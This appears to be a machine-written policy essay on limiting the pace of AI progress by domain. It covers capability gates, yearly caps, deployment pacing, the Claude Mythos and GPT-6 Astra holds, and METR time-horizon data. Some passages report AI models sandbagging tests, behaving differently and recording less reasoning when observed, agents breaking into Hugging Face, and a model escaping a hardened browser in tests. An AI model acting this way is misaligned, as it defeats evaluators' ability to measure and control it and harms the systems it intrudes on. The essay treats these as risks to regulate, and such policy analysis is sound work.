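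One way to turn gates into a rate is to require a minimum interval between them. If gates are three doublings apart, a three-year interval limits average growth to one doubling a year, which is as fast as defenders can absorb it. But cyber ability could still grow by nearly three doublings in the first year and then stay just below the next gate for two more. At the end of that first year, defenders would have absorbed one doubling and be nearly two behind. The largest gap is *d* × (1 − *a*/*g*), where *d* is the number of doublings between gates, *a* is the number defenders can absorb each year, and *g* is the number by which ability grows each year during the sprint. Placing gates closer together therefore shrinks the gap. With gates one doubling apart and a year between them, the same growth rate would leave defenders at most two thirds of a doubling behind.

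Closer gates need finer tests, though, and OpenAI has instead reduced its levels to two per category. Critical is worse than High, but nobody has said how many doublings separate them, or whether the gap in biology is similar to the gap in cyber security.

The other way is to cap the yearly gain directly. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers could agree to limit growth in AI capability "to a certain rate per year". The proposal covered frontier AI as a whole and didn't give a rate or a unit. A limit for a single domain could use time horizons where they exist. For example, if the best model can complete cyber tasks that take an expert 16 hours, nobody would be allowed to build one that exceeds 32 hours within the next year, or 64 within two.

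Measurement error is a serious problem for such a cap. If evaluators can only measure a model's horizon to within a factor of two either way, the error is as large as the year's allowance of one doubling. They could then fail to distinguish a developer that made no progress from one that used its full allowance. Averaging over several models or a longer period would help. Biology doesn't yet have an accepted scale to which a regulator could apply a cap.

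So a regulator can set gates today in every hazardous domain, but can set a yearly cap only in the few that have a suitable scale.

### Amodei's ladder

Amodei's proposals over six months of 2026 show how a domain-by-domain approach can start with gates and move towards rates.

In June he compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and argued for an agency like the one that certifies aircraft in the United States. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo independent testing in four areas: cyber security, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas. This restriction is partly meant to prevent political abuse, since an agency with a general power to stop AI models could use it to punish a company it disliked.

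The September essay added a graded list of possible agreements with China. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, the public policy professional Aditya Sinha counts four levels. From lowest to highest, they are a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, testing before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems), and a full pause.

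The first level forbids a use of AI rather than limiting its abilities. Two governments could ban AI-assisted biological weapons without agreeing on how capable a model may be in biology, and neither would have to give up a medical application. The second level makes permission to proceed depend on tests, so governments have to agree on the tests. Limits on the pace of progress begin at the third level, where they apply to one domain. A rival government has more to lose and more to hide at each successive level.

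In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made the speed limit one of five principles in his outline for US law. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, and pacing the frontier more broadly. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that Amodei compared the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away.

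Amodei relies on capability thresholds, which puts Anthropic on the side of capability tests, while OpenAI would use perplexity. thezvi wrote in late November that Anthropic had said it preferred capability evaluations, and complained that it had not named a concrete metric to use instead. The complaint is fair, since a regulator who wants to test hacking skills directly still needs to know which test to use and what score is too high.

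The two companies' positions are closer than this suggests. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from the end of November, calls perplexity the company's closest approximation to a model's IQ and proposes using it "alongside other evaluations" to set capability thresholds. One could set a general gate using perplexity and separate gates for cyber operations and biology, and stop at whichever was reached first. The general gate would give some protection against abilities nobody had thought to test, and the domain gates would catch a specialised model that the general gate missed.

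### Limiting only automated AI research

Fist and Khan focus on one domain, the automation of AI research and development. They want the US government to prepare now in case it has to slow progress there. They don't think the evidence yet justifies slowing down, and they look for policies that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be smaller than feared.

They argue that automated research could bring forward dangers that would otherwise arrive much later, giving defenders less time in every other domain. They ask what would happen if jumps like the one in hacking skill that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model arrived every week, or every day. They also argue that automated research could reduce people's role in overseeing the work, making it more likely that a model with harmful tendencies will help design its successors before anyone notices.

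They describe a third danger that has little to do with technical safety. Companies already appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. If progress sped up, the same delay would put a company much further ahead of everyone else, perhaps with a large advantage in hacking or persuasion.

A limit on AI research affects every domain, because that research improves them all. The proposed waiting period gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months, and all improvement depends on using the latest model to build the next one. A wait of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, then lengthens a generation to about eight and a half months and cuts the rate of progress by 29%. In the three-domain example, cyber ability falls from 3 doublings a year to 2.1, biology from 1 to 0.7 and office work from 0.5 to 0.35. Anthropic's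 own 14-day wait cuts each rate by about 7%. Both percentages are upper estimates, since researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

At today's rates, then, this is a poor way to protect network defenders. Cyber ability still grows twice as fast as they can manage, and biology has slowed for no reason. But Fist and Khan are thinking about a possible future acceleration. Suppose that automated research doubled all three rates, to 6 doublings a year for cyber ability, 2 for biology and 1 for office work. A limit that prevented this would keep biology at the one doubling a year that its institutions can absorb. It would leave cyber ability at 3, so defenders would still need a separate limit on cyber ability. Office work would lose some progress that it could have absorbed.

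As Fist and Khan acknowledge, it is uncertain whether such an acceleration will happen. A shortage of computing power could hold it back, or progress in fields where answers are easy to check, like mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer a limit that does little unless research speeds up. A rule that bars a new model from working on its successor for 60 days slows research least when AI contributes little to it, and more as AI contributes more. A fixed yearly cap on general capability doesn't adjust in this way.

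Fist and Khan think that, with the right preparation, AI could improve faster and spread more widely than it does now while the risks of automated research stay manageable. Their position treats domains separately, even though the one they focus on, automated research, contributes to progress in all the others.

### Pacing deployment instead of ability

The options so far limit what models can do. Another is to control where people use them instead. Hospitals, banks, courts and power companies already have regulators, and each regulator could decide how quickly to allow AI in its field. A hospital might begin with a system that drafts letters, then allow one that suggests diagnoses to a doctor, and only years later allow one that orders treatment by itself.

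The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor supplied much of the reasoning behind this in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products across the economy. They argue that adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because people and organisations change slowly. On this view, the speed of progress in the laboratory matters much less than it seems to. They would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents than restrict who can build capable models.

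Sector rules are useful for pacing because they can be applied even when a model's capabilities can't be separated. A country can allow a model to do accounting and forbid it to plan surgery, even if the model can do both. Each regulator also knows its own sector, so it has a better chance than a central agency of estimating how much change the sector can absorb.

Amodei's worry about medicine is a partial reply. Sector regulators may set the pace far too low because they get blamed for approving a harmful drug, but rarely for delaying a useful one by five years. If so, deployment rules would hold AI back longest in the sectors where it could do the most good.

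A bigger difficulty is that the worst dangers come from activity that sector regulators don't control. A health regulator's limits on AI wouldn't stop criminals from breaking into hospital systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test that involved no product or customer, so no sector's deployment rules would have applied. Sector pacing could probably handle office work, and it may be the best tool for medicine and finance. For cyber operations and biological weapons, a country would still have to limit either the models or who has access to their dangerous abilities.

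Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues for nearly the opposite combination. She points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could keep using the ones they have. She thinks today's models could transform science, medicine and the economy, and that nobody is close to making full use of them. If she's right, beneficial domains have less to lose from a general slowdown than the three-domain example suggests, since much of their progress would come from better use of existing models. This weakens the case for separate limits a good deal, though not for fields that need abilities no model has yet.

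### Dangers that are not on the list

A domain limit covers only the domains that somebody has listed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's framework counts a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. This leaves out harms that nobody can yet measure, and a slow, diffuse harm unless it is irreversible.

The companies' lists also differ. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it with rules about how people may use its products, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own a few months later. OpenAI put several other abilities on a list for further research, including a model's ability to copy itself without help and to underperform on purpose in tests. Deliberate underperformance is a problem for the whole approach, because a model that hides its abilities can appear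 to be below the limit in every domain.

Amodei concedes that lists go wrong. Anthropic found with its own voluntary policy that minor requirements could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A company can revise its policy in a few weeks, but a legislature may need years. So in 2024 and 2025 he asked for transparency first and binding rules later, once the dangers had become clear. In 2026 he thinks four dangers have become clear. That seems a sensible way to choose the first domains, but it can't protect anyone from a danger that becomes clear only after it has done harm, and Pachocki's argument for a general limit is strongest for dangers of that kind.

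### Where one domain ends

Separate limits also create an incentive to argue about where one domain ends and another begins. An AI system that finds security flaws can help a company fix its software or help a criminal attack it. Biology covers both vaccines and the viruses they protect against, so "leave biology alone" would be a reckless rule in practice, though it sounds reasonable in the three-domain example. A regulator would have to separate drug design from weapons work, which draws on much of the same knowledge. When OpenAI assessed Astra in August, it reported significant advances in both coding and cyber security.

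Anthropic's 14-day wait already sets different limits for different kinds of research. It forbids using a new model for research that would make future models more capable but allows work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work belongs in which category. The distinction is hard to draw even in good faith. For example, a better method for getting a model to follow instructions makes the model both safer and more useful as a research assistant.

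Under separate limits, a company that has used up its cyber allowance can call its next project software testing. The boundaries between domains matter less under a common limit, because a company gains nothing by reclassifying a project. Regulators in other fields face similar disputes, and they usually judge a product by what it can do rather than by what its maker calls it. For AI, that would mean running the cyber tests on every advanced model, including those sold for accounting.

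### Checking many limits at once

Each limit needs its own tests, specialists and rule for what counts as crossing it. More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of flagging it at least once. A regulator can make every test more lenient, but then dangerous models are more likely to pass.

The tests are becoming less reliable. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or show less ability than it has. Perplexity is harder to fake because evaluators can compute it directly from the probabilities the base model assigns.

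The problem is worse between countries. Sinha, in The New Indian Express, recalls that the 1963 nuclear test ban covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea but left out underground tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. Amodei takes the later SALT agreements on nuclear missiles as his model for a speed limit on AI self-improvement. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

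By this standard, the lower rungs of Amodei's ladder aren't easy either. Satellites can't detect violations of a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons any more than they can detect a training run. The ban may still be worth signing, because neither side gains much by cheating, whereas a country that secretly broke a speed limit on AI research could gain a great deal.

Within one country, evaluators who work inside the companies could do much of the checking. They could see which tests a model had taken and what work it was doing during a waiting period. Sinha objects that the companies invite and contract these evaluators and can redact some of what they write, whereas a bank examiner works for the regulator. Written reports are an even weaker check. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined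 company to game, and notes that Anthropic wrote a separate document to satisfy California's transparency law alongside its own policy.

Competition puts pressure on all of these limits. Rodriguez points out that since 2025 OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. With separate limits for several domains, one careless company in each is enough to give the others a reason to loosen their limits there. A law that applied to every developer would remove that excuse within a country, if its regulator could run the tests without relying on the companies' own results.

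## A common pace set by the most dangerous fast-moving domain

If a model's abilities in different domains can't be separated enough to limit each one on its own, a regulator has to choose one speed for the whole model. The obvious candidate is the fastest speed that is acceptable in the most dangerous domain. In the three-domain example, every domain would slow to a third of its current speed, so that cyber ability doubles only once a year.

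In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a whole model largely because of its hacking skills. The companies explained each decision separately and didn't announce a general rule about pace, so the rule examined here is an inference from what they did.

### Why one domain might decide for all

AI could cause a catastrophe through a single domain. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year AI creates a 2% chance of a disastrous cyber attack and a 0.2% chance of an engineered epidemic. Halving the cyber risk would lower the yearly chance of at least one disaster from about 2.2% to 1.2%, while eliminating the epidemic risk would lower it only to 2%. Safety in biology and office work does not offset the danger in cyber operations.

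The rule also suits the way developers build these models, because all of a model's abilities depend on one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic says the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview results directly from its broader ability, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws. If so, Anthropic had no separate cyber component to leave out, and anyone who stole the weights would get the hacking skills along with everything else.

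Enforcement may be simpler too. An inspector in a data centre can probably detect a large training run more easily than they can determine what the model is learning from it. But this advantage applies mainly to a complete stop. To slow a model's progress to a third of its speed, a regulator still has to measure that progress, and must do so in every hazardous domain to know which one should set the pace.

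### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in training, the model looked so capable that Anthropic arranged a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use it widely. This was the first delay, and the company had never held such a review before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the review was meant to make sure the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Staff got access on 24 February.

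On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not be made generally available, largely because of its cyber ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many of them.

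Anthropic was much less worried about the other hazardous domains. It judged, with substantial uncertainty, that catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It also concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Concern about one domain therefore kept the public from using a model that was also substantially better at office work and at helping with research. According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's own policy didn't require this decision, so a competitor with the same policy could have decided differently.

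The model did go to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cyber security. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

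Meanwhile, Anthropic was working on safeguards that would let it release models of this strength. Quartz (2026) reported in April that Anthropic hoped to learn from releasing a weaker model, Opus 4.7, first. On 9 June it released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests. The release came nine weeks after the April announcement and fifteen weeks after staff got access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company moved from judging existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version.

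According to thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, the only earlier case of this kind was GPT-2, which OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 and which turned out to be harmless. OpenAI acted on a general worry about what machine-written text might do, while Anthropic could point to specific flaws in software that people were using.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's hold was more complicated because it was caused by both Astra's own hacking ability and the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

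On 7 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused only the internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported the announcement as a slowdown of the model's release.

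On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI described the cost and the delays to its research as great. It also estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, an increase that would continue after the pause.

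On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical rating. In expert tests, the model broke out of a hardened web browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, but now considered the safeguards sufficient and planned to release the model soon. Only a small group of testers would initially get access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

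The September post attributes the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident, so the pause shouldn't be counted as a response to Astra's test results alone. Both causes were in the cyber domain, though, and the delays affected much more than cyber work.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic continued developing its next models | two-week pause in some reinforcement learning; largest run on hold until 28 August |
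| Internal use | 24-hour wait before wide use | pause from 7 August for work that missed the new security requirements |
| Public release | withheld; a model of the same class followed nine weeks after the announcement | delayed by several weeks |

OpenAI's experience also weakens the argument that a single stop is easier to check. Right after the break-in, it stopped its strongest models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume, and gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new systems. Within weeks, the stop had a long list of exceptions, and an outside inspector would have had to check each one.

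Both companies let one domain delay the whole model, but neither slowed AI to a pace that network defenders could keep up with. Treating the 25 days from 7 August to 1 September as a complete stop is generous. Even so, if a generation of models takes six months and cyber ability doubles three times a year, adding a 25-day stop to every generation lowers the rate only to about 2.6 doublings a year. To lower it to one doubling a year, each generation would have to take eighteen months.

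As with other capability thresholds, OpenAI could go ahead once its own safeguards were ready. Under the worst-domain rule, it would have had to wait until hospitals, banks and power companies were ready too. Anthropic had acknowledged in April that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

### Why the fastest domain need not set the pace

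So far, cyber operations have set the pace in the example because AI improves fastest there and every institution can absorb one doubling a year. Once institutions differ, the fastest domain may not be the one that needs the strongest brake. The regulator should divide the growth in each hazardous domain (*g*) by what its institutions can absorb (*a*), and go by the largest result:

common pace = 1 / (largest *g*/*a* among the hazardous domains)

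The result is how fast AI may progress, as a fraction of its current speed. If the largest ratio is below 1, nothing has to slow down.

Suppose health agencies can absorb only a quarter of a doubling a year, perhaps because factories for vaccines and protective equipment take years to build. The ratio for biology is then 4, compared with 3 for cyber operations, even though AI's cyber ability is growing three times as fast.

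| Domain | AI growth (doublings a year) | Institutions can absorb | Ratio | Growth if cyber sets the pace | Growth if biology sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Biology | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Office work | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

A regulator who watched only the fastest domain would make a fairly small mistake here. If everything slowed to a third of its speed, biology would outpace health agencies by a twelfth of a doubling a year, compared with three quarters if nothing slowed. But if the agencies could absorb only a tenth of a doubling a year, biology at full speed would grow 10 times as fast as they could manage, and slowing it to a third would still leave it growing more than three times as fast.

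Existing gaps can change the order again. If institutions are *b* doublings behind and the regulator wants them to catch up within *T* years, AI can grow by only *a* − *b*/*T* doublings a year in that domain until then. Suppose network defenders are one doubling behind and should catch up in two years. Cyber ability may then grow by only 0.5 doublings a year, which gives a ratio of 6. Cyber operations set the pace once more, and AI progress in every domain slows to a sixth of its speed until the defenders catch up.

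If accounting firms could absorb only a tenth of a doubling a year, office work would have a ratio of 5 and, without the restriction to hazardous domains, would set the pace for medicine. Slow adoption of office software may be expensive, but it doesn't justify delaying new drugs. The ratio also counts a lag of one doubling as equally serious in every domain. A regulator who thinks a lag in biology is worse can use a lower *a* for biology.

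### Benefits that wait for another domain

The main drawback of a common pace is that people wait longer for the benefits of AI in domains that posed no problem. Suppose useful new therapies need a model whose biological ability is two doublings beyond today's. That model arrives in two years without a limit, but it takes six years if cyber operations set the pace and eight if biology does. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expresses a deep hope that AI will advance science and develop new therapies, although the essay is mainly a call for caution.

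The Mythos models show this drawback on a small scale. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the earlier Mythos 5 improved on healthcare tests as well as on cyber security and biology, yet Anthropic limited it to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain queries, including those about cyber security and biology, to an older model. A biologist whose question triggers the safeguard therefore gets an answer from the older model, even if the question is harmless.

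*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, favours restrictions narrowly tailored to specific, measurable risks over broad ones motivated by hypothetical risks. The worst-domain rule only partly meets that standard. Its trigger can be quite specific, like Astra's escape from a hardened browser, but the restriction that follows is as broad as possible. Supporters can reply that nobody has a narrower tool that works when all the abilities share one set of weights. That reply depends on evidence that the abilities are hard to separate. If a developer could remove most of a model's hacking skill without much loss of its skill in biology, the delay in medicine would be hard to justify.

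Rodriguez's point about the unused abilities of existing models also applies here, so the loss is smaller than the six or eight years suggest, at least for work that today's models can already do.

### AI as a tool for defence

Slowing AI also slows the people who use it to protect others. Pachocki considers this the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expects defenders to need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He thinks there is now only a short time to use the best available models to make critical systems more secure.

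The argument changes the arithmetic, because what defenders can absorb now depends partly on AI progress. Let them absorb *a*₀ doublings a year by their own efforts, and another *k* doublings for each doubling of AI ability. Then

yearly growth of the gap = *g* − (*a*₀ + *kg*) = (1 − *k*)*g* − *a*₀

If *a*₀ = 0.4 and *k* = 0.2, defenders absorb one doubling a year when AI advances by three, as in the original example, and fall behind by two. If AI slows to one doubling a year, they absorb only 0.6, because their own tools improve more slowly, and fall behind by 0.4. AI would have to slow to half a doubling a year to keep the gap from growing. So when *k* is below 1, the pace may have to be slower than the simple calculation suggests, because defenders rely on AI. Slowing down leaves defenders worse off only if *k* is above 1, so that each doubling helps them absorb more than one doubling.

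That calculation assumes that attackers and defenders slow down together, but Pachocki is concerned with dangers posed by *other* AI. Suppose a rival developer keeps going and attackers can use its models, which still double in cyber ability three times a year. If the careful developer slows from three doublings to one, defenders who depend on its models fall behind by 2.4 doublings a year instead of 2. The defence argument is therefore much stronger against one company slowing down alone than against a limit that binds every company.

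The argument is also stronger against a pause in training than against a delay in release. Anthropic's partners found the 10,000 flaws during the weeks when the public couldn't use Mythos Preview. Giving the model to defenders while keeping it from attackers increased how much the defenders could absorb, without any further training of the model. But after a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a patch and get people to install it, and a faster model doesn't necessarily make a hospital install updates sooner.

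Pachocki warns against letting the need for defence become an excuse for recklessness. He doubts that any company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He expects voluntary slowdowns to become common and wants widely mandated safety standards to follow. An AI system that its makers can't reliably control would also be unreliable for defence.

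### Disputes over the list

A common pace would give companies more reason than separate limits to fight over which domains are listed as hazardous, and over each measurement that determines the largest ratio. In the example where biology sets the pace, a company that persuaded the regulator to take biology off the list would see everything speed up by a third, including products unrelated to biology. Under separate limits, it would gain only in biology.

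AI companies already have commercial reasons to care about cyber security, the domain that held up Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cyber security as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Admitting that these skills are too dangerous to sell would be expensive for the company, but so would a customer using them for an attack.

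The same incentive can do some good, because a company that wants to move faster gains by helping the institutions that hold it back. If biology sets the pace, the company has a reason to pay for vaccine factories or disease monitoring rather than network defence, which would not raise the limit. It would have no such reason under a fixed limit on general capability.

Dangers that nobody has listed are harder to deal with. A common pace slows them too, whereas separate limits would let them grow at full speed. If a model would develop the same dangerous skill in persuasion under either scheme, people have three times as long to notice it when every domain moves at a third of full speed. They may still notice too late, because the regulator set the pace without knowing about that skill.

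### When the leading domain changes

The domain that sets the pace can change quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI was preparing for its models to reach the High level in biology. By February 2026 it had released the first model it treated as High in cyber security, and by September it had given a model its first Critical rating in any domain, also for cyber security.

Under a common pace, a change in the growth of the domain that sets the pace changes the limit for every domain. Suppose the limit for biology is a quarter of normal speed, and it applies to every domain. A new training method then doubles biology's underlying growth from one doubling a year to two. Biology must now be slowed by a factor of 8 instead of 4, so the permitted pace for everything falls to an eighth of normal. A company that makes accounting software would progress half as fast because of an advance in biology. Investors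 and customers would have trouble planning around such a limit.

Measurement errors can also make the regulator slow AI more than necessary. Suppose three hazardous domains all have a true ratio of 2, but each estimate is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5, independently of the others. There is a seven in eight chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the regulator would slow AI to 40% of its speed when 50% would have been enough. Adding domains or using less precise tests makes this bias worse, because the rule always uses the highest estimate.

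A regulator could average several rounds of tests and phase in each change. In the virology case, lowering the pace steadily from a quarter to an eighth over a year would leave health agencies an eighth of a doubling further behind than an immediate cut. That might be acceptable in exchange for a more predictable limit if the agencies had started ahead. If they were already behind in biology, the regulator would have a good reason to cut the pace at once and raise it again only gradually.

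## How far rates differ, and whether domains advance together

Every calculation so far has used invented rates: three doublings a year in cyber operations, one in biology and half a doubling in office work. Researchers have measured rates for software, mathematics and cyber operations. For biology they have mostly test scores, which don't convert into doublings in any obvious way, and for much of office work they have very little data. This is a problem for pacing AI by domain, because biology is one of the domains where a wrong limit could do the most harm.

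### METR's comparison across benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) is the broadest comparison on a single scale. METR had first measured time horizons on software and research tasks, and wanted to know whether other fields followed the same trend. It used many leading models' public scores on nine existing benchmarks and estimated how long people would need for the tasks in each.

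The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Let *t* be the time a person needs for a task and *h* the model's 50% horizon. Then

chance of success = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, which is a quarter for a question with four options and zero for an open question. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on METR's own software tasks. Ignoring guesses, a model with that slope succeeds on half the tasks at its horizon, 35% of tasks twice as long and 23% of tasks four times as long.

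When a benchmark reported separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR could estimate the horizon *h* and the slope β together. For the many benchmarks that publish only one overall percentage, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. When it tried this shortcut on its own tasks, the results were within a factor of two of the original horizons and usually within 25%.

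The human times are rougher than the formula makes them look. Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on competition mathematics questions and got 24 of 28 right. For programming puzzles, he used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for the three difficulty levels, based on how long such problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. For self-driving, METR took the average distance Tesla's software covers before the driver has to take over and converted it to minutes using assumed speeds. If drivers take over once an hour on average, at random, the 50% horizon is about 42 minutes.

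In science questions, contest mathematics and software, leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these doubled every two to six months. The horizon on METR's software tasks doubled about every four months, in the middle of the group. Among the trends METR singles out, horizons doubled fastest on a mock mathematics contest, about every three months, and slowest in Tesla's self-driving, about every 20 months. These rates are equivalent to about four doublings a year and 0.6 doublings a year, a wider gap than the sixfold one in the three-domain example.

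But most of the gap comes from the cars, and a driving system isn't a general-purpose model. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Among the benchmarks for general-purpose models, the slowest rate is about a third of the fastest. A single limit for those fields would still be badly wrong for some of them, but less so than in the example.

On tests where a model has to operate a desktop or a website, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, but they were growing at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is a little under two years, which fits METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. If this holds, one target rate could suit computer use as well as software and reasoning, and the institutions affected by computer use would have more time to prepare.

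The past trend may not hold. In the main desktop benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks were involved in more than 75% of a sample of failures. Such a narrow fault could keep models' scores low for years and then disappear in one generation, producing a burst of growth that the trend wouldn't predict. METR had very few fields with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether those fields would catch up or stagnate.

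### Where time horizons stop working

Time horizons only make sense if longer tasks are harder, which isn't the case in some fields. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half the models.

The time-horizon measure fails most clearly on video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline would put its 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes, which is absurd for a 2024 model. A question about a long film may depend on only a few moments in it, so the film's length is a poor guide to how hard the question is. METR tested whether irrelevant footage explained the problem by using a benchmark that marks which segments matter, but still found little or no relationship between length and success.

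On a set of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model also had no significant relationship with what the client paid. Even where a task's length predicts its difficulty at first, the relationship can fade as models approach a benchmark's maximum score. By mid-2025 the best models did almost as well on the longer science questions as on the shorter ones, so METR could no longer measure those models' time horizons reliably.

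Researchers also tend to publish tests in areas where they expect progress, and developers can easily train on tasks that a computer can score. Both would make AI progress look faster than it is across work as a whole. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. METR left tests of dangerous abilities for future work, so its comparison has no separate time horizon for biological weapons or cyber attacks.

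### The figures for 2026

Horizons in software have since grown so long that METR's tasks can barely measure them. According to the METR tracker, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In its January update, METR (2026) said it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, a gap larger than a year's growth under a cap of one doubling a year.

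The growth rate depends on how one calculates it. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of 89 days for 50% horizons since 2024, or about 4.1 doublings a year, before a March correction lowered the values for recent models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, later used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for 80% horizons since late 2024, or about 2.9 doublings a year. To slow software to one doubling a year, a regulator would have to cut the rate of progress by three quarters according to the January figure, or by two thirds according to AISI's.

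The meaning of a long horizon is also becoming less clear. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) observes that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. None of the tasks includes a manager who answers questions. So if a model had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could replace a person who does a three-year project with regular advice from a manager, or one who does it alone.

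Domains still differ greatly in level. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, so at one doubling every four months, a field that far behind software would take more than three years to reach software's current level. Software would also have advanced by then.

### Cyber operations

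AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) shows how quickly an estimate of progress in cyber operations can go out of date. AISI measures the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024, when the first models trained to reason step by step appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

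The estimate of how fast cyber ability is growing rose from 1.5 doublings a year in November to about 2.6 in February. A regulator who wanted to bring growth down to one doubling a year in November would have set a proportional brake that cut the rate by a third. By the February estimate, the same brake would have left cyber ability growing at 1.7 doublings a year.

To make the test harder, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and used a simple setup. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or longer. Within the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. If a model completes every long task, its horizon is longer than the test can measure.

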